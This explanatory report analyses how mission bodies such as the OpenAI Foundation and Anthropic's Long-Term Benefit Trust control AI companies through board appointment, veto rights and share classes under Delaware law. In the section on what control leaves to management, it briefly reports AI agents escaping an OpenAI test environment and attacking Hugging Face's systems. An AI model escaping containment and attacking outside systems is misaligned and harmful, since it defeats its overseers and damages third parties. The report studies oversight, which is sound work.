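# Board majority or veto rights: how a mission body can hold power over an AI company

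## What kinds of power can a mission body hold over a company?

A mission body is a nonprofit, trust or committee whose task is to hold a company to a stated public purpose. Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence have one. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an independent trust called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects most of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as the company's outside lawyers, explains why the founders wanted the Trust. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, saw few laws or norms constraining the companies that build it, and wanted a legal structure that would commit Anthropic to safety while letting it earn profits for investors.

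A mission body's powers depend on ordinary company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state whose corporate code governs both companies.

### Boards, stock and charters

Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the charter (the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document) provides otherwise. In practice, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and the executives run the company day to day. A quorum is a majority of the directors, and decisions need a majority of those present, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more.

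Stockholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. Stockholders otherwise vote only on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. A stockholder who dislikes a product launch has no right to stop it, but can vote for different directors.

A company's charter can depart from one share, one vote. It can create several classes of stock and give one class the right to elect some or all of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. In the 2025 Engadget article *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, published before OpenAI settled its present structure, the law professor Michael Dorff described three ways to put a nonprofit in charge of a company. The nonprofit could own most of the ordinary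 shares, own shares with extra votes, or own a class of shares whose holders elect a majority of the board. Dorff thought the third was best. A nonprofit with 51 of 100 ordinary shares loses its majority if the company issues two more to somebody else, whereas new shares do not dilute a class's right to elect directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the equity but appoints the whole board.

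Both Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company under the OpenAI Foundation, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

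The balancing duty is loose. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Members of the public have no claim under the statute, even if the company's conduct affects them greatly. PBC status therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit in a given decision but largely leaves the choice to them. The statute doesn't appoint an outsider to press the board to pursue the mission, but a mission body can fill that role.

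### Whom a director serves

Under Delaware law, a director appointed by a trust owes duties to the corporation and all its stockholders together, like any other director, and is not the trust's representative. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, quotes a 1987 decision to the same effect, and the state's Court of Chancery restated the rule in April 2026 in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote that Delaware law "does not generally recognize constituency directors", in a passage that Jenkins reproduces in *Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

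Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) describes two other rulings from the same spring on how closely directors may work with those who appointed them. In *Zync v. Porsche Investments*, an investor had placed one of its employees on a three-member board. The company alleged that he held up urgent financing because he would not act without the investor's approval, and that it had to close as a result. The court allowed claims to proceed against both the director and the investor. In *DSM Holdco v. Demoulas*, by contrast, a chief executive's sisters had appointed three outside directors to a five-member board over several years. Those directors consulted the sisters, tried to work with the chief executive, and then dismissed him when he seemed ready to stage a second employee walkout and customer boycott. The court upheld the dismissal after a trial.

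A mission body may choose directors who care about its mission, talk to them and replace them, but it may not order them to do something it knows would harm the company. At a PBC, the balancing duty also requires every director, including those elected by ordinary investors, to consider the mission.

### Choosing, blocking and deciding

Appointment power is the right to elect and remove directors, who then make the decisions. A veto right is the right to block a decision but not to make one. A charter or contract lists the decisions a veto covers, called reserved matters, and the company needs a named holder's consent before it goes ahead with any of them. The board holds the power to make decisions by default. It can delegate much of that power to a committee of directors, but no committee can change the bylaws or approve a merger in the board's place.

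The facts alleged in *Guilbeau* show how differently a board seat and a veto can work. Holders of Footprint's Class A stock could name one of the company's ten directors. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Delaware Courts opinion, that director sat on the committee that recommended a financing under which the Class A holders would recover 4% of their investment if the company later sold for $1.2 billion. Two other investors had the right to block the deal. Both consented after the company agreed to spend $10 million buying back shares from one and $35 million on the shares of the other. These are one side's claims at an early stage of a lawsuit. If they are right, the seat did not protect the Class A holders, while the vetoes were valuable because the investors who held them were willing to sell their consent. A mission body that can profit from consenting has the same temptation.

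AI companies can combine these powers in four main forms.

- Full appointment power: the mission body appoints and removes every director. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI Group PBC.
- Phased majority: the mission body starts with a minority of seats and gains a majority at set dates or milestones. Anthropic's Trust began with the right to elect one director of five and can now elect four of seven.
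- Minority seats with vetoes: the mission body appoints fewer than half of the directors and must consent to a list of reserved matters, such as the release of a new model. Investors bargain for similar lists, as the lenders to MPower Financing, a student-loan PBC, did when they obtained consent rights over mergers, new debt and the hiring and firing of managers.
- Mission committee: a committee has its own authority over safety or mission questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which sits inside the nonprofit, can require the company to halt a model release.

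A company can use more than one of these at once, as OpenAI does.

### Four directors, or two and a veto

Suppose a PBC has seven directors and two possible charters. Under the first, a trust (the "majority trust") appoints four directors and has no other rights. Under the second, a trust (the "veto trust") appoints two directors, and the company needs the trust's consent before it releases any model. Under both, ordinary stockholders elect the remaining directors, and every vote goes by simple majority.

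Suppose the CEO misleads the board. The majority trust cannot dismiss the CEO itself, a limit that NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also notes in the case of Anthropic, but its four directors are a quorum by themselves and can do so by four votes to three. If one of the four sides with the CEO, the motion fails, and the trust has to replace that director before the board votes again. The veto trust's two directors need two allies from the other five. The veto doesn't directly help them dismiss the CEO because it can only block decisions. Even a consent right over the hiring and firing of executives would only let the trust protect a CEO or refuse a successor. The trust might threaten to hold up every release until the CEO leaves, but a court can ask whether it is using its contractual right reasonably and for the purpose the parties shared.

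If the company is about to release an unsafe model, however, the veto trust has the advantage. It can withhold consent, and the company would breach its charter by going ahead. The majority trust depends on its directors hearing of the release, calling a meeting and voting in time, and the decision may never reach the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that under OpenAI's own framework the CEO or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board. The veto also has a weakness, because it covers only what the charter defines as a release. If the definition includes only public launches, the company can still use the model internally.

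A sale of the company by merger needs the board's approval and then a stockholder vote. The majority trust's directors can reject an offer, and since July 2026 they have had firmer legal ground for refusing the highest bidder. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the MPower case, which concerned the *Revlon* rule that directors selling control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The Court of Chancery held that the rule does not bind the directors of a PBC, who have other interests to weigh, but left open whether some modified form of close review survives. The veto trust's directors would lose the same board vote five to two, and a veto over releases does not cover a sale. New owners might also rewrite the document that contains the veto. At Footprint, a new version of the governance agreement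 removed all the Class A protections, along with the Class A director's seat.

Neglect is the hardest case for a veto because if management gives the safety team too little staff and computing power, the trust has no proposal to refuse. The majority trust's directors can set a budget, demand reports or replace the executive in charge. The veto trust can only refuse the next release until the work is done, which may be too late if the danger comes from a model in internal use. Adding sales to the list of reserved matters would let the veto trust block a sale. No addition to the list would solve neglect or the problem of a dishonest CEO, because somebody has to make a decision to fix either one, and a veto can only block decisions.

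### Formal and real authority

All of this assumes that the trust and its directors know what is happening at the company. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds an economic model around that assumption. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A superior who knows little about the options will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, because overruling it blindly could turn out worse. The paper's examples include a board and its management.

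In the model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (management) each try to learn which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, while the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction $\alpha$ of that. Learning costs her $g_P(E)$. When the principal has formal authority, her expected payoff is

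$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The first term covers the cases in which the principal knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers those in which she does not and approves the agent's proposal. Suppose a part-time board understands one decision in five ($E = 0.2$) and management understands nine in ten ($e = 0.9$). Although the board has formal authority over every decision, it makes its own choice only 20% of the time and approves management's choice 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough and nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole show that real authority shifts further towards the subordinate when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when oversight is split among several superiors who must all agree before they intervene.

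In the same model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information, since a well-informed superior would overrule him. Appointment power can therefore make management less forthcoming with the board that most needs to know. The other relevant result favours vetoes. If some projects would do the superior real harm, and the subordinate can prove which ones, even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until she sees the proof. A small trust with a veto over releases could work this way, by demanding evidence that it could not have produced itself. How well this would work is less certain, because the trust must be able to check the evidence, and evidence that a new AI model is safe is seldom so easy to verify. Both results are also purely theoretical and assume one superior and one subordinate, so they are better at showing where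 control may be lost than at predicting how much.

### Four tests

Speed is the time from when the mission body, or a director it appointed, learns of a problem to when a binding decision takes effect. It depends on the problem. For example, the veto trust stops a release at once but may never manage to remove a CEO.

Resistance to capture is harder to measure. A mission body is captured when it comes to serve the people or interests it exists to check. This can happen through money, the choice of members, friendship, or dependence on management for information. For example, many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker she thinks it is hard for directors in that position not to be dazzled by the potential profits.

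Investor acceptability is whether investors will supply the capital a company needs while the mission body keeps its power. According to Engadget, OpenAI argued in December 2024 that at its scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Anthropic still went public in November 2026 with the Trust's board majority in place.

The last test is how each form would have performed in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days under pressure from employees and investors. The test covers what the mission body could have done given the same facts, and whether its decision would have survived the same pressure. OpenAI's board had the full formal right to dismiss Altman, but most of the directors who voted to do so soon lost their seats.

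## How does full appointment control by a nonprofit work?

The directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which has no stockholders to vote them out. The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, make the serving directors the nonprofit's only members. Only members can elect directors, remove them with or without a reason, or amend the bylaws. Lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating because its directors choose their own successors.

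### Control without ownership, 2019 to 2025

By 2019 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had realised that donations would not pay for their plans. To raise $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes this history in detail. A limited liability company (LLC) does not need a board or voting stock, and its owners can decide who runs it in a private contract called an operating agreement. OpenAI kept most of its governance terms private, but the nonprofit's directors had full control of the LLC.

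OpenAI's nonprofit board had full appointment control even though the nonprofit held very little of the equity. Microsoft came to own 49% and committed up to $13 billion, while the nonprofit's stake was about 2%, according to 2023 press reports cited in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them in writing to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

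OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that Microsoft's chief executive could not tell OpenAI what to do, despite the billions he had committed. The operating agreement also put the charitable mission ahead of every other duty, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a May 2025 letter. The nonprofit's directors could therefore vote to dismiss the CEO, as they did in November 2023, without asking investors or weighing investors' losses against the mission.

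### Why two attorneys general set the terms

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped the idea in May 2025, after what it described as discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had a say because a charity has no owners, which leaves the state to sue its directors if they stray from its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

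Delaware's review took more than a year. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, with conditions, not to object to a new structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, and the cap on profits ended. California's conditions are in a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

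### Electing and removing directors

The Foundation's power now comes from a special class of OpenAI stock, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Fried and Reiter, citing the company's charter, explain that even one Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in any election of directors, so it can fill every seat.

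The Foundation's choice of directors is limited. Most of them must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. The attorneys general also expect the Foundation to further the mission when it appoints and removes directors, and Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general could intervene if it did not.

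Other stockholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the voting power not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the full board in any twelve months. The company began with seven directors, and on a board of that size they could remove up to two a year. OpenAI's *Our structure* omits this right and mentions only that the Foundation can replace directors at any time.

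The two-thirds vote needed for removal is a high bar. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every ordinary share carries one vote, the investors would need two-thirds of the 74% that the Foundation does not own, or about 49% of all shares. Microsoft could block any removal by itself, because its 27% is more than a third of that 74%. Not For Private Gain instead describes the clause as requiring a two-thirds vote of all the company's stockholders. In that case, the investors would need about 90% of the shares outside the Foundation, unless the Foundation voted with them. Share sales since the closing have probably shifted these percentages.

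Even after a successful vote to remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal right "appears to have little bite". Not For Private Gain expresses more concern, because investors could use the right against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Two removals a year could not turn a board of seven against the Foundation, but an individual director might hesitate to anger stockholders who can remove her.

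### What protects the special stock

Appointment power is worth little if the company can amend it away. The Foundation therefore also has veto rights over six reserved matters. While it holds OpenAI's Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of the charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets, or agree to certain equivalent transactions;
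- issue more of OpenAI's Class N stock;
- issue or create other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock, mainly for use in acquisitions;
- change the charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation as holder of the special stock.

Including mergers in the last item closes a gap, because a merger can replace a company's charter in one step, and a veto over only ordinary amendments might not apply. The word "disproportionately" leaves a smaller gap, because a change that hurt every class of stock equally might not need the Foundation's approval. The exceptions for Class B look less dangerous. They suggest that Class B stock carries some vote on directors, but if the special stock always has a majority of those votes, Class B holders cannot outvote it, however many shares the company issues.

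Ben & Jerry's illustrates the danger. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would control the subsidiary's board and protect its social mission. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to Fried and Reiter, the new parent then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year term limit, which made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving a board of two, both appointed by the parent. The former directors are challenging the changes in court and may win.

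OpenAI's arrangement is harder to undo from outside. Under the Foundation's 2017 bylaws, only its directors can change how directors are chosen. The company also can't adopt a bylaw that reduces the Foundation's appointment power without the Foundation's written approval. But the Foundation can give that approval, and its board can also surrender the special stock. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so many of those granting an approval would also have requested it.

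The main outside check on such a decision is a notice period. The Foundation must tell the California Attorney General at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, an amendment that materially reduces its rights under the special stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it. The attorney general has no veto, and to stop the change would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching the agreement or their duties to the charity. The list does not include outright surrender of the special stock, though that would probably count as a change of control.

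These clauses will come into use in an initial public offering. OpenAI has filed its first paperwork for one and reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. In a September 2026 review of OpenAI's commitments, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation still held the special stock and that the company had not amended its charter since the recapitalization. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing.

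### If the Foundation sells its shares

The Foundation's 26% stake is ordinary equity. The California terms tie its power to appoint directors only to its separate special stock, so it could sell all of its ordinary shares and still appoint every director. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) presents this as a risk investors should know about.

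A sale would change the Foundation's incentives, however. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. While it owns these assets, holding back a profitable product costs the Foundation money that it could spend on its charitable programmes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed over caution. Without these assets, the Foundation would be freer to put safety first, but investors would have a controller that shared none of their losses.

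### What the control reaches

Before 2025, the nonprofit's board ran the business and could dismiss the CEO itself. The Foundation now has to work through the company's directors. If they refused to dismiss the CEO, it would have to replace them first. The Foundation still has a great deal of power, and no investor can outvote it.

The directors' duties have changed more. Under the old operating agreement, the mission came first in every decision. The new charter keeps that rule only for safety and security, and the ordinary PBC balancing duty applies elsewhere. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision in which commercial interests might now prevail. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.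 Neither safeguard remains, and the Foundation's say over AGI now comes from its power over the board and its approval rights on safety.

Some commitments depend entirely on whom the Foundation appoints. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. Directors who believed in the promise could still honour it, and the Foundation could choose directors for that reason.

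State supervision partly makes up for the narrower duty. Members of the public still cannot sue, but an attorney general can act against a charity's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that this includes acting against a Foundation that appoints, or fails to remove, company directors who undermine the mission. A private trust or an investor with the same appointment power would not necessarily be supervised by a public official. Supervision works only if the official learns of the problem and chooses to act. California's attorney general has told Bracy's coalition that an investigation of OpenAI is under way.

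### What it leaves to management

Unless the directors step in, the CEO and staff still decide everything below board level, including what to research, whom to hire, how to test a model and when to resume a test that has gone wrong. The events of summer 2026 showed how much is left to them. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the decisions that OpenAI's employees made before the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

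OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of the Foundation's directors knew of the earlier warning signs. If they did not, their appointment power did not help. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Foundation had formal authority, the right to replace everyone at the top of the company, but real authority over the decisions that led to the attack lay with people several levels down who knew what the agents were doing.

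The Foundation can use the company's resources to narrow that gap. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. These resources could support a full-time team to monitor the company. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of such a team, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified earlier that year that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain is a critic working from public documents, so it may have missed staff whom OpenAI has not announced. But Taylor's description does not suggest that the Foundation sees day-to-day oversight as its job.

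### Older foundation-owned companies

Nonprofits have long controlled large businesses, but seldom ones with outside investors whose interests may conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Fried and Reiter cite Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which answer to mission bodies but have no outside investors. The Hershey Company and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter consider the missions of their controlling entities highly aligned with those investors' interests.

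Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's is a closer parallel, because its mission could clash sharply with investors' interests. For about two decades, its independent directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities. In 2022, Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a similar case. They argue that mission bodies that investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little, harming both the investors and the mission.

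Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different conclusion. Its directors had authority over the social mission and the brand, but Unilever kept control of operations and finance, so it could make a deal with the licensee without them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board and must approve any sale of material assets, so it would be much harder to bypass in the same way.

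## How does a phased majority work?

Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC from the start. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three.

The idea goes back to 2021, when the documents for an early Anthropic funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, Anthropic reworked the legal structure, turning the committee into a trust, and searched for suitable members.

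### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees pursue a stated aim. In an ordinary trust, they hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's aim matches the company's own, and that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The Trust has seats for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

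A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. The trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no public official with the same right, whereas two attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation. The people who can sue the trustees therefore seem to be mainly those the Trust is supposed to check, and they are more likely to sue trustees for doing too much than too little.

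The Trust elects directors through a class of Anthropic stock called Class T. It now holds a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which has no economic rights. The Trust therefore loses no money when a product is delayed, whereas a delay can reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. But the Trust probably can't sue directors who neglect the mission, because one share with no economic value falls short of the minimum stake a stockholder needs to enforce a PBC's balancing duty, so it has to rely on choosing and replacing directors.

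### Why Anthropic phased it in

The Trust's share of the board was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority within four years. The charter set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had already raised $13.7 billion by November 2024.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. The structure was an experiment, and a gradual start would let the company correct mistakes before the Trust had full power. It also supposed that a young business works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, and that checks matter more as the business grows and affects more people.

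The second reason is debatable, because a young company makes many lasting decisions, including which investors to accept and whom to hire. The funding milestone partly answers this objection. A developer that raises billions of dollars is usually about to train larger models, so tying the Trust's seats to fundraising gave the Trust more power at roughly the time its oversight would matter more. Investors also knew from the charter that the Trust would gain a majority. In the same 2023 changes, Anthropic created a board seat for investors in that year's funding round and later ones.

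The Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the Trust then made up a majority. By early October they no longer did, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops on the forum LessWrong. Four of the board's seven seats were for the Trust, but one of those four was vacant, so the Trust's appointees were only three of the six sitting directors.

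### What the Trust could do with a minority

On a board of five, one director needs two allies to win a vote, and two directors need one more. While the Trust held a minority of seats, it could not dismiss the CEO or stop a release unless other directors agreed. Its directors could still speak at board meetings, and the Trust had three other powers.

One of the trustees' rights was advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice is much weaker than a veto right, because the company can go ahead without the trustees' approval. But it gives them time to object, or to make sure the director they elected knows what is at stake.

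The trustees could also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, so this right could have mattered more in the early years than one vote in five. But Morley and colleagues note that Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. At OpenAI, the Foundation's own board settles any disagreement about which resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

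Most changes to the Trust's powers needed the trustees' consent. Without this rule, the directors and investors could have cancelled the later stages before they took effect.

Even with a majority of the board, the Trust's appointees could not always have acted alone. loops describes a rule in earlier versions of Anthropic's charter under which certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by investors. With three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), the appointees would have fallen just short and needed another director's vote. Anthropic has since dropped the rule.

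### Five classes of stock

When Anthropic prepared to go public, it rebuilt its voting structure around five classes of stock. NDTV Profit describes the classes based on the company's S-1, the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, adds details on who holds each class.

| Class | Holder | Votes on | Economic rights |
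|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General stockholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General stockholder matters, including the election of all other directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
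| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |

Class N lets a company invest heavily in Anthropic without gaining influence over the board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public.

Founder LLC's members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including CEO Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the vote.

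Issuing new stock does not dilute this majority. If the Class A shares carry $A$ votes in total, the Class F share carries

$$F = \frac{0.501}{0.499}\,A \approx 1.004\,A.$$

If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' single share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If the company issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 11.04 billion. The founders also own roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares together, including certain options, and the votes from those shares are part of the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

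According to thezvi, employees hold Class E almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most personal gain have the most say. Class E matters mainly for changes to the Trust.

### The seventh seat

Published accounts disagree about how many directors the Trust controls. Stokel-Walker writes that it can appoint and remove four of seven. The Associated Press, in a report La Nación published as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, counts three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The Associated Press expects the founders to control the committee.

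The two counts are consistent if the Trust has four seats but fully controls only three. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who together form a majority of the board. A majority of seven is at least four, which supports Stokel-Walker's number, and the word "generally" leaves room for an exception. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, also describes the Class T directors as a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier". The seventh seat is most likely a Class T seat with an extra condition attached.

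The condition gives the founders a say over the seat that decides which side has a majority. Founder LLC has no vote in the election of Class T directors, but a committee on which founders have enough influence can reject the Trust's nominee or protect a seventh director whom the Trust wants to remove. Because the committee's role is to consent to removals that the Trust wants, a seventh director who sides with the Trust against the founders should be just as safe from removal.

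Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors on their nominating committees, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder controls the election of most directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that the Trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption. The company has used it to place Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on its nominating committee. Her seat alone does not show that the founders will control the committee's decisions, because that depends on who the other members are and how they vote.

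### Counting the votes

Suppose the Trust's three unrestricted directors propose a motion that the three directors elected by stockholders oppose. Directors may vote as they think best, whoever chose them, so either group may split. If neither does, the seventh director's vote decides whether the motion passes four to three or fails three to four. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied at three to three and the motion fails.

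A tie favors management, because management runs the company unless the board intervenes. A tied vote on dismissing the CEO leaves the CEO in place, and a tied vote on halting a release lets the release go ahead. The nominating committee could therefore protect management from the Trust by refusing to approve a seventh director, without having to find one friendly to the founders.

A tie helps the Trust when the company needs the board's approval, as it does for a merger. While the seventh seat is empty, the Trust's three directors could block a merger by voting against it. Once the seat is filled, they would lose only if the seventh director joined the other three in favour. But this depends on how the charter treats ties. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the CEO break them. If that rule survives, the founders' side would decide tied votes.

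A board of seven normally needs four directors for a quorum, so the Trust's three directors cannot hold a valid meeting unless the seventh director or one of the three elected by stockholders also attends.

| Decision | What it takes | Can the Trust bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace any of its three unrestricted directors | The Trust's vote | Yes, alone |
| Fill the seventh seat or remove its holder | The Trust and the nominating committee | Only with the committee's consent |
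| Replace any of the other three directors | A stockholder vote in which Founder LLC has 50.1% | No |
| Dismiss the CEO or halt a release | A board majority, four votes if all seven attend | Only if its three directors win over another |

The Trust can therefore replace three of the seven directors by itself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing some of them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". If a CEO had misled the board, a trust that could freely replace four directors would eventually get its way, because it could keep replacing any who sided with the CEO. Anthropic's Trust can do this with three seats, but a seventh director who supports the CEO can stay as long as the committee withholds its consent.

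The Trust's side might instead win over one of the three directors elected by stockholders. Before the listing, investors chose one of them, Yasmin Razavi, who had no obvious reason to always vote with the founders. But Founder LLC, with its 50.1%, now decides who fills all three seats, so a director who helped remove a founder could expect to lose the next election.

A board majority can also change who sits on the board's committees, unless the charter or bylaws fix their membership. Four directors could replace the members of the nominating committee, and the new members could then nominate a new seventh director. But the Trust would need a fourth vote to do this, and if it had a reliable fourth vote, it would have little reason to change the committee.

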